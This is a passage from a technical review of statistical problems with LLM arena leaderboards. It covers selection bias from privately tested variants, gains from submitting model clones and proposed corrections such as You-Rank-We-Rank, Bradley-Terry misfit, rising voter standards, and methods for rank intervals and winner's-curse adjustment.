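
When the variants are equally strong, selection damages coverage much more than any sampling rule on the main board does. A 95% interval around the higher of two variants' scores still contains the true score 95% of the time, but when it misses, it is nearly always too high. Coverage falls to 78% for the best of ten, 50% for the best of 27 and 28% for the best of 50. Anytime-valid intervals have a similar problem because their guarantee covers one model. It would cover the winner only if the platform divided the permitted error among all the variants, including those the developer withdrew.

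New votes correct the score, as Arena argues, but the interval's coverage recovers more slowly. After another 3,000 votes, the overestimate for the best of 50 has halved to 7.1 points, but the interval has also narrowed, from ±12.4 to ±8.8, and it covers the true score only about 68% of the time. At 30,000 total votes, the overestimate is 1.4 points and coverage is about 90%.

Errors in rank also shrink slowly as votes accumulate. Suppose a rival company releases a single model that is as good as each of the 50 variants. At 3,000 votes each, the variant with the highest score outranks the rival's model 98% of the time. That variant is still ahead about 90% of the time at 6,000 votes and 70% at 30,000. Press coverage of a launch mostly depends on the ranking at 3,000 votes.

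The simplest remedy is to score the released model only on votes that arrive after the developer has chosen it. This removes the bias completely, but the interval from 3,000 fresh votes is ±12.4 points, compared with ±8.8 if the private-test votes are pooled with them. Pooling gives the smaller typical error for up to about a dozen equally strong variants, beyond which the fresh votes alone are more accurate.

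### The "preliminary" tag

In its reply, Arena instead proposed marking a score "provisional" until 2,000 further votes had arrived after release, but only if the provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. Until April 2025, Arena had listed a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes, counting from the start of the test. At that point, the highest score among 50 equally good variants would have been 17.5 points too high. The 2,000 further votes would have halved that error.

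Under the policy of April 30, 2026, Arena marks the score of any privately tested model as "preliminary" until it has "enough fresh votes", however many variants the provider tried. The policy doesn't specify how many votes are enough or whether the private votes stay in the score. The bias disappears if they are removed but only shrinks if they stay. Private tests may now end at 1,000 votes, and the best of 50 equally strong variants would then start almost 25 points too high, as the table shows.

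Arena also adopted a rule aimed at cases like Llama 4. A provider that wants a score before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score and evaluates the model again.

Arena has clearly followed one of the researchers' five recommendations, by publishing a list of retired models. It did not adopt a ban on withdrawing scores, a cap on private variants per provider (such as three), retirement in equal proportions across licence types, or the uncertainty-based sampling rule from its own 2024 paper. Providers can still withdraw a variant at any time, and the policy doesn't require anyone to publish how many variants a provider tested. A reader who sees a "preliminary" tag therefore cannot tell whether to subtract 4 points or 14 from the score.

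### Submitting the same model twice in public

Developers can benefit from selection even without private testing. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse whether developers gain by submitting copies, or clones, of the same model. They assume that every submitted model goes public, the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, and each pair of models gets the same number of votes, s. In this setting, developers want the top model on certain leaderboards, such as the one for all models or the one for models with downloadable weights.

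A clone has two effects. It gives the developer another score from a fresh sample of votes, and so another chance of a lucky result. It also adds a competitor that every other model must face, which shifts all the fitted scores slightly up or down. Hays and colleagues prove that the second effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes per pair. The first effect then dominates, so an additional copy raises the developer's expected payoff if the model has a real but uncertain chance of coming first on leaderboards the developer values.

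In their simplest example, ten developers with equally good models each have a 10% chance of first place. If one of them submits five copies of its model, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%. With enough copies, it approaches 100%.

To measure the effect on a real leaderboard, Hays and colleagues treated Arena's scores from January 1, 2026 as the true scores and simulated new votes with up to five clones of each model. Some models gained seven or more places from a single clone. The largest gains, around eight places on average for some models, were on the coding, expert and multi-turn boards, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair. Gains on the main text board were much smaller because it had more votes. The very best and very worst models gained almost nothing, partly because few other models had scores close to theirs.

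These figures probably describe the worst case for ranks, because the analysis uses strict ranks without ties. Clones would gain less on a board that reported models with overlapping intervals as tied. The analysis also assumes an equal number of votes per pair, which leaves out adaptive sampling. If a board sampled models by score, for example by giving the top ten triple weight, a clone with a luckily high score would receive more votes, which would correct its score sooner.

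### You-Rank-We-Rank

Hays and colleagues propose a ranking method that makes clones nearly worthless without detecting them. In You-Rank-We-Rank, each developer must submit an order of preference for its own models. The platform fits the Bradley-Terry model as usual and then lowers some of the scores:

corrected score of a model = the lowest fitted score among that model and all models its developer ranked above it

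Suppose a developer submits two copies of one model and, before seeing any votes, ranks copy A above copy B. If A scores 1510 and B scores 1525, the platform lowers B to 1510. If A scores 1525 and B scores 1510, nothing changes. The developer's best score is A's own fitted score in both cases. Because the ranking came before the votes, the second copy gives the developer no extra chance of a lucky result. Under the current method, the best score would be 1525 in both cases.

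The guarantee is approximate. A developer can gain at most a small amount by submitting anything other than one copy of each distinct model, whatever order it submits and whatever other developers do. That amount shrinks towards zero as the votes per pair and the number of models grow. The remaining gain comes from the shift that a new competitor causes in other models' scores.

The method can also make scores more accurate. If every developer orders its models correctly, the method never increases the largest score error on the board. In the simulations, the average gain in rank from cloning was close to zero, though a few models still moved up by about two places. The corrected ranking was closer to the true one on all six boards, often by dozens of swaps between neighbouring models. Errors in the developers' own orderings reduced this advantage, but it disappeared only when the number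 of wrongly ordered pairs was about as large as the number of models.

A developer may have reason to submit a false order of its models. Suppose it has a strong proprietary model and a slightly weaker open one, and only the open one has a chance of topping a leaderboard. If the developer submits the true order, an unlucky score for the proprietary model can pull the open model down, so it does better by ranking the open model first. Hays and colleagues offer two variants of the method that address this. One applies the correction separately within each leaderboard. Developers then do best by submitting the true order at any number of votes, but two models may appear in different orders on different leaderboards. The other enforces a developer's order only between models whose confidence intervals overlap, so a wrong order can be set aside once there are enough votes to separate the intervals.

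The second variant's guarantee weakens by the probability that at least one interval on the leaderboard misses its true score. If adaptive sampling or too few votes made the intervals too narrow, a clone that scored high by luck could have an interval that doesn't overlap its twin's, and the correction would not apply to it.

You-Rank-We-Rank also assumes that all models are submitted at the same time. On a live leaderboard, a developer could add clones one at a time and rank each new one above the last until one got a high score. Hays and colleagues leave this problem open.

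The method also does not address the private testing that Singh and colleagues criticised. A developer that tests 50 variants privately and releases one adds only one model to the ranking, so there is no second copy to lower its score. Hays and colleagues think private tests can help developers rank their own models, provided that the public ranking excludes the private votes.

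## What a score measures when the Bradley-Terry model does not fit

Every correction so far has tried to bring a published score, or the interval around it, back to the model's true score. A true score exists only if the Bradley-Terry formula holds for every pair of models. If the formula is only an approximation, somebody has to decide which approximation the leaderboard should publish. That decision sets the estimand, the exact quantity being estimated. Views on leaderboard intervals differ first over the estimand, before any question about coverage, because an interval can cover one estimand and miss another.

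With a very large number of votes, an unweighted fit settles on the scores that maximise

Σ over pairs i < j of πᵢⱼ [ qᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ + (1 − qᵢⱼ) log(1 − pᵢⱼ) ]

where πᵢⱼ is the pair's share of all battles, qᵢⱼ is the true rate at which i beats j, and pᵢⱼ is the rate that the scores predict. Each bracket is largest when pᵢⱼ equals qᵢⱼ. If one set of scores achieves this for all pairs at once, it maximises the sum whatever the shares are, and sampling affects only the precision. Otherwise the scores are a compromise between pairs, and the pairs with more battles pull harder on it.

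### Three models in a circle

Suppose voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. If the platform shows each pair equally often, every model wins half its battles and the fit gives a three-way tie. Now suppose it shows A-B and B-C k times as often as C-A. By symmetry the gap from A to B equals the gap from B to C. If x is that gap in log-odds and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), A's actual wins match its predicted wins when

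k(0.6 − σ(x)) + (0.4 − σ(2x)) = 0

For k = 10 the solution is x = 0.303, which puts A 53 Elo points above B and B 53 points above C. The fit predicts that A beats C 65% of the time, but A wins only 40% of their battles. If the platform instead shows C-A ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the order reverses. The table gives the results for 21,000 votes.

| Battles A-B / B-C / C-A | A's lead over B (Elo points) | A's lead over C (Elo points) | Published order |
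|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 / 7,000 / 7,000 | 0 ± 7 | 0 ± 7 | Three-way tie |
| 10,000 / 10,000 / 1,000 | +53 ± 7 | +105 ± 9 | A, B, C |
| 1,750 / 1,750 / 17,500 | −30 ± 12 | −60 ± 5 | C, B, A |

None of these intervals reveals the problem, because even a sandwich interval is an interval for the scores that best fit the platform's own mix of pairs. More votes would narrow the intervals around the three contradictory answers without resolving the contradiction.

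A milder sampling rule has a smaller effect. If only B gets the triple weight that LMArena gave the top ten models in 2025, A-B and B-C appear about three times as often as C-A, and the gaps are 28 points each. Earlier votes affect which models get that weight, so the unweighted fit has no fixed target.

The Bradley-Terry ranking can depend on how often each pair is compared, even without a preference cycle. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which model A beats B and C about 60% of the time each, and B beats C about 88% of the time. With equal sampling, the fit puts B about 20 points above A, because B's large margin over C counts for more than A's narrow wins. If the platform shows A and B together ten times as often as the other pairs, A leads B by 58 points.

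Weighting each battle by the inverse of its pair's count, as described earlier, removes the dependence on πᵢⱼ. In the circle, the three models then tie whichever pairs the platform favours. The weighted scores still depend on which models are on the board. Suppose a near-copy of C joins, ties with C, and does as well as C against A and B. With all six pairs counting equally, B comes first, 17 points above the two versions of C, and A comes last, 17 points below them. No win rate has changed, so this shift does not come from the luck that makes submitting clones advantageous.

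### How badly the formula fits real votes

A single score per model can reproduce a table of win rates exactly if and only if the log-odds of the win rates add up to zero around every closed loop of models. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), a paper on ranking AI agents, states this condition for Elo ratings, and Xing proves the version for Bradley-Terry scores. The loop in the example adds up to 1.22, or 211 Elo points.

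Even if the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, sampling noise would keep scores from fitting the observed log-odds perfectly. Xing therefore measured how much of the variation in log-odds no set of scores could represent, and compared it with what noise alone would produce. Xing started with 57,477 Arena battles and dropped ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. No set of scores could represent 4.2% of the variation in these data. In 2,000 simulations where the Bradley-Terry model was exactly right, this share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% one time in twenty.

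The formula is slightly wrong. Xing estimates that, after allowing for noise, scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. By the same paper's approximation, this corresponds to a typical error of about 15 Elo points in a pair's gap, or two percentage points in its win rate. An error of that size matters for a single pair but has less effect on a score, which averages over many opponents. On a board of 50 models, if the errors are unrelated, changing from equal weights to triple weights for the top ten would shift a typical score by only about one point. The shift would be larger on a board with few models, or one where each model has only a few regular opponents.

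Some errors are related, however. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for such errors where choice theory predicts them. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of Duncan Luce's 1959 axiom, under which the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. The standard objection involves near-copies, such as a red bus and a blue bus. People compare them on the few details that differ, so the better one should win more often than its overall appeal implies.

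Bakshi and colleagues tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024, covering 129 models. They labelled each pair in advance as two versions of one model, two sizes of one generation, two models from one lab, or unrelated. They then fitted

log-odds that i beats j = kᵢⱼ (θᵢ − θⱼ)

with one multiplier k for each kind of pair and k = 1 for unrelated models. The estimates were 1.37 for versions, 1.26 for sizes and 1.12 for models from the same lab. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. Llama 3 70B, for instance, won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive battles against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against common opponents imply 60.3%.

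The gap between those two models is 105 Elo points when estimated from direct battles and 73 when estimated from indirect ones. A platform that often pairs siblings would therefore publish a wider gap than one that seldom does, even with the same voters and models. This hardly affects the ranking on Arena, because about 89% of votes there compare unrelated models. When Bakshi and colleagues refitted the leaderboard with the multipliers, models moved 2.2 Elo points on average and 8 at most, and no two siblings swapped places.

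The multipliers are more certain for some kinds of pair than for others. The one for versions is estimated from 17 pairs, and its 95% interval runs from 1.20 to 1.76. The estimates also depend on how ties are counted. Related models tie more often than unrelated ones, and when Bakshi and colleagues counted ties as half-wins, as Arena does, the three multipliers fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17.

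Arena votes cannot test the rest of Luce's axiom, which concerns what happens when a third option appears, because an arena shows only two answers at a time. Bakshi and colleagues tested it by having four AI judges choose among two or three answers to 200 Arena prompts. Replacing an unrelated third answer with a near-copy of the first raised the odds of judges choosing the second over the first by about 10%, as the bus example predicts. Within individual prompts, the increase was only 3% and the interval included zero, so some of the effect may come from related models doing well and badly on the same prompts.

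Nobody has established why votes depart from the formula. Xing attributes the misfit to limited attention. A voter may split evenly between two answers because they are equally good or because the difference is hard to notice, and we cannot tell which from votes alone. This explanation fits the finding that the misfit was largest on coding prompts. But it also implies that votes between hard-to-distinguish answers should be closer to even, and votes between near-copies were unusually decisive. Pooling different voters and prompts can also create cycles. Games show similar problems. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games are transitive, so stronger players usually beat weaker ones, but that the gaps between players do not add up as Elo requires. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) reports that real game data fit neither the Bradley-Terry formula nor the assumption that skills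 and matchmaking stay constant.

### Standards that rise over time

Voters can change too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes between fixed model versions from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average level of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs with many votes in both years. It also rose by 1.90 points a month among votes from the same network address, so changes in who votes cannot fully explain the trend. Controls for language, difficulty and topic barely reduced it.

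This is a change in absolute standards, and a Bradley-Terry score is relative. The stronger model's share of decisive votes did not change in 2024. The effect on scores depends on how a platform treats "both are bad" votes. Suppose the stronger model always wins 66.5% of decisive votes, ordinary ties stay at 19% of all votes, and decisive votes fall from 70% to 56% of all votes, about the fall that Chen and colleagues estimate for January to August 2024. If "both are bad" votes count as ties, as they do in Chen and colleagues' own ratings, the gap between the two models shrinks from 82 to 65 Elo points. If the platform discards those votes and keeps the ordinary ties, the gap shrinks from 92 to 87. If only decisive votes count, the gap does not change.

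The flat trend in decisive votes is reassuring but not very precise. Its 95% interval for those months includes changes of up to 1.9 percentage points in either direction, or about 15 Elo points at that win rate. The trend is also an average, so some pairs could have moved up while others moved down. In the second half of 2023, when votes were few, the stronger model's share was less stable and at one point fell 9.4 percentage points below its starting level.

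If relative preferences drift even a little, a platform that changes its sampling weights can rank equal models unequally. Suppose A and B are equally good, and each beats a reference model R 60% of the time in one month and 50% in the next, perhaps because users start asking more questions that R handles well. A is new in the first month, so the platform gives it five times as many battles then, while B gets its extra battles in the second month. A therefore ends up with a higher score than B.

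| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Win rate over both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against R | 5,000 battles, 60% won | 1,000 battles, 50% won | 58.3% |
| B against R | 1,000 battles, 60% won | 5,000 battles, 50% won | 51.7% |

The fit puts A 47 points above B. Weighting by pair count doesn't change this, because both pairs have 6,000 battles. Those weights balance the pairs but not the months within each pair. Votes did not influence the sampling here either, so the error can occur even when sampling depends only on age. Such sampling is harmless when preferences are constant.

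The same thing happens in marketing experiments. *Best of Three Worlds* (2024) describes an algorithm that kept shifting traffic to the message with the better running average, even though the other message did better on most days. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison reverses when groups of different sizes are pooled. *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation* (Qin and Russo, 2022) proposes an algorithm that adjusts for the circumstances of each observation, which can be just its date.

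An arena has several ways to make the same adjustment. If it records the sampling probability of each battle, it can use those probabilities to weight the battles so that both months count equally and A and B each get 55%. This fails for a model that did not exist in the first month or that the arena retired before the second. In that case, the arena can either compare models only over the period they share or estimate the drift from models that stay on the board throughout. Chen and colleagues tested a drift estimate on the "both are bad" votes. For each of 18 fixed models, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that drift from the model's own record. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The method works only if the drift is the same for all models, and a shift towards coding questions, for example, would affect some more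 than others.

### Voters who want different things

Voters disagree even in the same month, so a score describes an average that may match nobody's taste. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two populations of users and six models. In the first population, 60% of users rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. In the second, ten groups of equal size each have their own ranking, and every user's favourite is a, b or c. In both populations, the alphabetically earlier model wins 60% of the time in every pair, so both get the ranking a to f, and no number of votes on separate pairs can distinguish them.

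For users who try only the top three models, that ranking works well in the second population, but in the first, 40% of them find only models they dislike. Haghtalab and colleagues borrow a criterion from the theory of committee elections. A top-k list is locally stable if, for every model outside the list, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on it. In the first population the list a, b, c fails because 40% of users prefer f to all three, which is more than the one-third limit.

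Haghtalab and colleagues tested whether this matters on Arena by simulating users from the July 2025 votes. They took the top 20 models, fitted a separate ranking for each of the 20 largest prompt categories, and drew users whose preferences varied around those rankings. The Bradley-Terry ranking's top four and top five were unstable when this variation was small, only its top five was unstable when the variation was moderate, and none of its top lists was unstable when the variation was large. Their own methods, which add models to the list for users whom the earlier choices serve badly, were stable in every setting.

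The proposal has two weaknesses. Its main theorem guarantees only that no excluded model is the favourite of more than about 16/k of users, where k is the number of models on the list. This sets no limit when the list has 16 models or fewer, so the evidence for such lists comes from the simulations. The proposal also needs several votes from the same person on pairs that the platform chooses one after another, but people cast fewer than three votes each on average in the data of Chiang and colleagues.

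In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) trace the disagreement to language. They analysed about 89,000 decisive Arena votes in 116 languages and found that the global top five models moved by 5 to 14 places on average between rankings for different language families. They propose publishing a few rankings instead of one, and report that five rankings together account for 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking at the same threshold.

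These figures overstate the case. Some of the groups had as few as 50 votes to rank up to 52 models, so chance alone would move a model many places. A vote also counts as explained if any one of the five rankings predicts it confidently, so two rankings in opposite orders would explain nearly every vote, whatever the voters thought. Moondra and colleagues also note that 72% of decisive votes cancel out against opposite votes, but a single population would produce the same figure if the stronger model won 64% of battles. Language may well matter, but a fair test would have to check predictions on votes not used in the fit.

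*Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) gives a way to rank models separately for each kind of task when there are too few votes to fit each task reliably on its own. The method assumes that a model's scores across tasks reflect a few underlying abilities, so votes on mathematics can improve the estimate for coding. On ten task categories and 30 leading models from Arena, it identified the top models much better than separate fits did when votes were scarce. The theory requires every pair of models to have a reasonable chance of being compared in every task, so it does not cover a platform that never pairs models with distant scores.

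### Which average to publish

An operator therefore has to choose a target, and more votes cannot settle that choice. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) recommends first defining the target as an explicit function of the preference rates, then building an estimator and interval for it. The paper points out that social choice theory offers no ranking method that is best by every standard. Its framework covers several targets, including the Borda score (a model's average chance of beating each of the others) and a version of the Bradley-Terry score. Its intervals assume independent observations, so an adaptive platform could not use them unchanged.

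| Target | What a higher score means | Who argues for it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over pairs | A better place in the closest Bradley-Terry fit, with every pair counting equally | Chiang and colleagues; Arena's weights since July 2025 appear to aim at it |
| Uniform over opponents | A higher average win rate against the rest of the board | Frauen and colleagues, as one option among several |
| Real use | More wins on the prompts, and among the users, that matter to the reader | Li and colleagues for tasks; Moondra and colleagues for languages |

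The first two targets put the models in the same order when every pair counts equally. The fit matches predicted wins to actual wins, so the model with the higher average win rate always has the higher score. Only the gaps between models differ. The Borda score has the advantage of not depending on any formula being right, but it shares the other weakness of an equal-pairs score, since adding a near-copy of one model changes every model's average.

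This choice also arises outside arenas. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) compares average accuracy on a fixed set of questions with Bradley-Terry scores computed from the same answers. With unlimited data, the two methods generally converge to different targets, so their rankings may differ.

Real use is the hardest target to define. Chiang and colleagues wanted a platform that would "more accurately mirror real-world usage", and Arena takes its prompts as users send them, while aiming to weight the pairs equally. Its published score therefore combines real users' questions with an even spread of opponents. An operator could instead weight opponents by how often people choose between them. Those weights would have to be fixed and published in advance, because an unweighted fit under a score-based sampling rule also gives the leading models more weight, but by an amount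 that changes with the ranking. For drifting standards, Chen and colleagues suggest publishing two measures, one tied to a fixed standard and one to what users currently expect.

A reader with a narrower question may not need a score. A company deciding whether its new version beats the old one, for example, needs the win rate between the two, which a Bradley-Terry fit tends to estimate as too close to 50%. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes between two related models were enough to estimate their win rate to within three percentage points. Estimates from votes against other opponents had an error of 2.5 points no matter how many votes the platform collected.

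## From score intervals to claims about rank

Unlike a single win rate, a model's rank depends on how its score compares with every other score on the leaderboard. People who agree on the estimand can therefore still disagree about whether a valid confidence interval for each score justifies a claim about a model's rank.

### Arena's rank spread

Arena publishes two figures for each model's place. The raw rank is the position of the model's score in the sorted list, with no ties. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst rank that the model could have, given all the models' confidence intervals:

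best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower end is above this model's upper end

worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end

Arena calls a model's best rank "optimistic" because it is the rank the model would have if its true score were at the top of its interval and every rival's were at the bottom. The "pessimistic" worst rank is the rank it would have in the reverse case.

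The leaderboard used to show only the optimistic figure, using a formula that Chiang and colleagues published in 2024. An example with five invented models illustrates the effect of the change.

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Raw rank | Old rank | Rank spread | Spread with Bonferroni intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1520 | 1515–1525 | 1 | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| B | 1512 | 1507–1517 | 2 | 1 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
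| C | 1502 | 1498–1506 | 3 | 3 | 3–4 | 2–4 |
| D | 1500 | 1488–1512 | 4 | 2 | 2–5 | 1–5 |
| E | 1485 | 1480–1490 | 5 | 4 | 4–5 | 4–5 |

Under the old rule, D ranked ahead of C despite its lower score. D has few votes, so its interval is wide, and a rival's interval is less likely to lie entirely above it. The raw rank removes this advantage, and the spread of 2–5 shows how uncertain D's rank is.

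Arena describes two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. This is a looser standard than requiring their score intervals to overlap. For example, A and D both have second place in their spreads, but their intervals don't overlap, since D's ends at 1512 and A's begins at 1515.

### How often the spread is wrong

Arena's announcement gives no confidence level for the spread. Both ends depend on which pairs of models have non-overlapping intervals, so the spread is wrong when the intervals of two equally good models don't overlap.

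If two models have equal true scores, their 95% intervals will rarely separate. Suppose both scores have the same standard error, σ, and independent errors. The intervals separate when the scores differ by more than 2 × 1.96σ, or 3.92σ. The standard error of the difference is √2 × σ, so the gap has to exceed 2.77 standard errors of the difference, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006. An ordinary 5% test requires 1.96. As long as the errors are normal and the standard errors are correct, the chance of a false separation for one pair can't exceed 5%, because the standard error of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two scores' standard errors, even if the errors are correlated.

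The trouble starts when the board has many models. If a hundred intervals each have 95% coverage, about five of them miss on average, and if the misses were independent, all hundred would be right only 0.6% of the time. The chance of at least one false separation among equally good models, with independent errors of the same size, grows quickly with their number:

- 4.4% for five models
- 15% for ten
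- 38% for twenty
- 98% for a hundred.

So Arena's rule keeps the family-wise error rate under 5% for up to five such models, but not for more. A leaderboard could realistically have ten nearly tied models, though not a hundred exactly tied ones.

Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) write in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* that ranks inferred from separate score intervals are generally invalid because their coverage can be either too high or too low. Both can happen because non-overlap is too strict a test for one pair of models and too lenient for a large group.

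Arena's intervals also depend on where the scale's zero is set. Two models with 3,000 votes each have intervals of ±12.4 points, which widen to ±17.6 if the board sets its zero at a third model with 3,000 votes. The third model's error is the same for both and cancels in their difference, so the estimate of the gap between them is as precise as before. But their intervals now stop overlapping only when the gap reaches about 35 points, instead of 25.

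### Simultaneous intervals and rank sets

Chiang and colleagues' ranking formula requires a simultaneous confidence set, one that contains all the models' true scores at once with 95% probability. With such a set, the chance that the old rank placed any model lower than its true rank is at most 5%. Swapping the interval endpoints in the formula gives the same protection against placing a model too high. However, the public leaderboard applied the formula to a separate 95% interval for each model, and the rank spread is also computed from separate intervals.

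The simplest fix is to widen every interval with the Bonferroni correction. For five models, this raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.58, which gives the intervals in the last column of the table. The 2024 paper instead uses a chi-squared region for all the scores together. This gives the same very wide intervals for single scores as the region for square-root weights. For a hundred models, its multiplier is 11.1, compared with 3.48 for Bonferroni.

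Economists have a better method. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, start from the differences between scores, since only the differences determine a rank. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, describe software for it. The steps are:

1. Compute the difference between each pair of scores and its standard error, using the covariance matrix of all the scores.
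2. Simulate many sets of normal errors with that covariance matrix. In each set, record the largest difference between two errors, measured in standard errors of that difference.
3. Take the 95th percentile of these maxima as the multiplier c, and give each pair the interval (difference) ± c × (its standard error).
4. Count the models that are significantly better and significantly worse than the one in question, which limits its rank on both sides, as in SERPANT.

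If step 2 includes every pair, the sets cover all the models' ranks at once. Including only the pairs that involve one model gives a smaller multiplier, but the sets then cover only that model's rank. A stepwise version narrows the sets further by testing the hypotheses in rounds.

In the five-model example, c is about 2.7 for all ranks at once. The resulting sets are identical to Arena's spreads, but they now come with a guarantee, and they are narrower than the Bonferroni sets. On larger boards, the methods give different results. The next table shows the gap in Elo points at which each method separates two models on a board of a hundred, using the earlier standard errors of 6.3 points at 3,000 votes and 2.0 points at 30,000 and assuming independent errors.

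| Claim and method | Gap needed at 3,000 votes each | Gap needed at 30,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| One pair chosen in advance, ordinary test | 17.6 | 5.6 |
| Separate 95% intervals do not overlap (Arena's spread) | 24.9 | 7.9 |
| Rank of one model chosen in advance, from differences | 29.5 | 9.3 |
| All ranks at once, from differences | 38.6 | 12.2 |
| All ranks at once, Bonferroni score intervals | 44.2 | 14.0 |
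| All ranks at once, chi-squared region | 141 | 45 |

Other methods fall between these rows. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, test one model against each rival and apply Holm's procedure, which sets the strictest threshold for the smallest p-value and relaxes it for each larger one. Chao Gao, Yandi Shen and Anderson Zhang published a method in 2023 for the rank of one Bradley-Terry competitor, which *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) summarises. Their method keeps Arena's counting rule but gives the rivals slightly wider intervals.

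Bootstrap intervals for ranks can often miss the true ranks when models are tied. To compute them, an analyst resamples the data, ranks the models each time and reports the range of ranks that each model usually gets. Neuhof and Benjamini compared these intervals with their own in simulations with 10 or 30 models. When some models were truly tied, the bootstrap intervals covered the true ranks 66% of the time on average, compared with 98% for theirs. Without ties, the bootstrap also reached 98%. Their standard is demanding, since an interval counts as correct only if it contains every place that the tied group occupies. If four models tie for seventh, it must include places seven to ten. Chiang and colleagues define rank so that all four are seventh.

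None of these methods corrects problems in the underlying scores. The version based on differences requires jointly normal scores and a reliable estimate of their covariance, so score-based pairing can undermine it in the ways already described. It also assumes that the scores are examined only once, on a date fixed in advance. The rank confidence sequences of Khosravi and Huo remove this restriction for benchmarks.

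### How close the top models are

In March 2026, Hays and colleagues reported that the first-ranked model on Arena won only 58% of its battles against the twentieth. That is a gap of about 56 Elo points, or about 3 points per place. If models were evenly spaced 3 points apart and each had an interval of ±4, a model's interval would overlap with those of two neighbours on each side, giving it a spread of five places. A new model with an interval of ±12 among these rivals would overlap with five on each side, giving it a spread of eleven places.

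Direct battles between two models rarely show which one ranks higher. According to Hays and colleagues, a pair typically has tens to hundreds of battles. After 100 battles, the observed win rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even the first- and twentieth-ranked models could appear evenly matched.

By November 2026, first and tenth place were at most 26 points apart, so the leader would beat the tenth model about 54% of the time. The top two were 7 points apart, and whether that is enough to rank one above the other depends on which comparisons are being made. If both models had intervals of ±4, the intervals would overlap and Arena would give both a rank spread that includes first place. Someone who had decided beforehand to compare only these two could still call the leader better, since the margin on the difference would be only ±5.7. Someone who wanted every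 rank on a board of a hundred models to be right would need a gap of about 12 points.

Ranking models separately for each task widens the rank sets, because each task has fewer votes. Avelar Menendez and colleagues let the scores of five models vary with prompt length. Beyond a certain length, the votes no longer supported an order among several of the models. Li and colleagues' pooling method substantially narrowed the rank sets for individual tasks on Arena's 2025 votes.

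### Correcting the winner's score

The winner's curse is a problem whenever a score is reported because it ranked first, even if every developer submits a single model. Correcting for the selection of the best of many private variants requires knowing how many there were. When all the models are on the leaderboard, their number and scores are public, so an analyst can correct for the selection.

One way is to give the winner a simultaneous interval, which is right whichever model turns out to win. But it makes the winner pay for every model on the board, including those with no chance of coming first. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, propose a "zoom correction" that charges mainly for the close contenders. In its simpler form, the lower end of the interval is r points below the winning score, where r solves

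α = Σ over all models j of S( max{ r, (Δⱼ − r) / 3 } )

Here α is the allowed error rate, Δⱼ is how far model j trails the winner, and S(x) is the chance that an estimate misses its true value by more than x. The winner and its close rivals each contribute S(r), the same as under Bonferroni. A model far behind contributes the chance of a very large error, which is close to zero. If no rival is close, r shrinks to the ordinary margin. The upper end comes from a similar equation with Δⱼ + r in place of Δⱼ − r. It is closer to the winning score because the main error to guard against is overestimation.

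Suppose a hundred models are spaced 3 points apart and each has 30,000 votes. The ordinary 95% interval for the leader is ±3.9 points, and the Bonferroni interval is ±7.0. The zoom correction gives an interval from 5.5 points below the leader's score to 5.1 above it. It also lists the models that could truly be the best, which are those within 2r of the leader. Here 2r is 11 points, so the list has four models.

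Zrnic and Fithian tried the zoom correction on Chatbot Arena data at the 90% level, when a version of ChatGPT-4o was in first place. By Bradley-Terry score, the zoom correction left only that model as a candidate for best, whereas the full correction also left a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. By raw win rate, the zoom correction left six candidates and the full correction left nine. One of the six was a GPT-3.5 Turbo version from March 2023, probably because it had met weaker opponents. The single winner by Bradley-Terry score is less certain than it looks, because the error estimates came from the standard formula for logistic regression, which assumes the Bradley-Terry model is exact.

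On benchmarks where every model attempts the same tasks, analysts can repeat the selection of a winner on resampled tasks to estimate how much the top score is overstated. *SOTA or Luck* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly draws m tasks at random with replacement from a benchmark's N, ranks the models on each draw, and records how much the top model's score on the draw exceeds its score on the full benchmark. The average excess, multiplied by √(m/N), estimates how much luck inflated the published winner's score. The method uses an m smaller than N because the ordinary bootstrap, which draws N tasks, is unreliable when models are tied.

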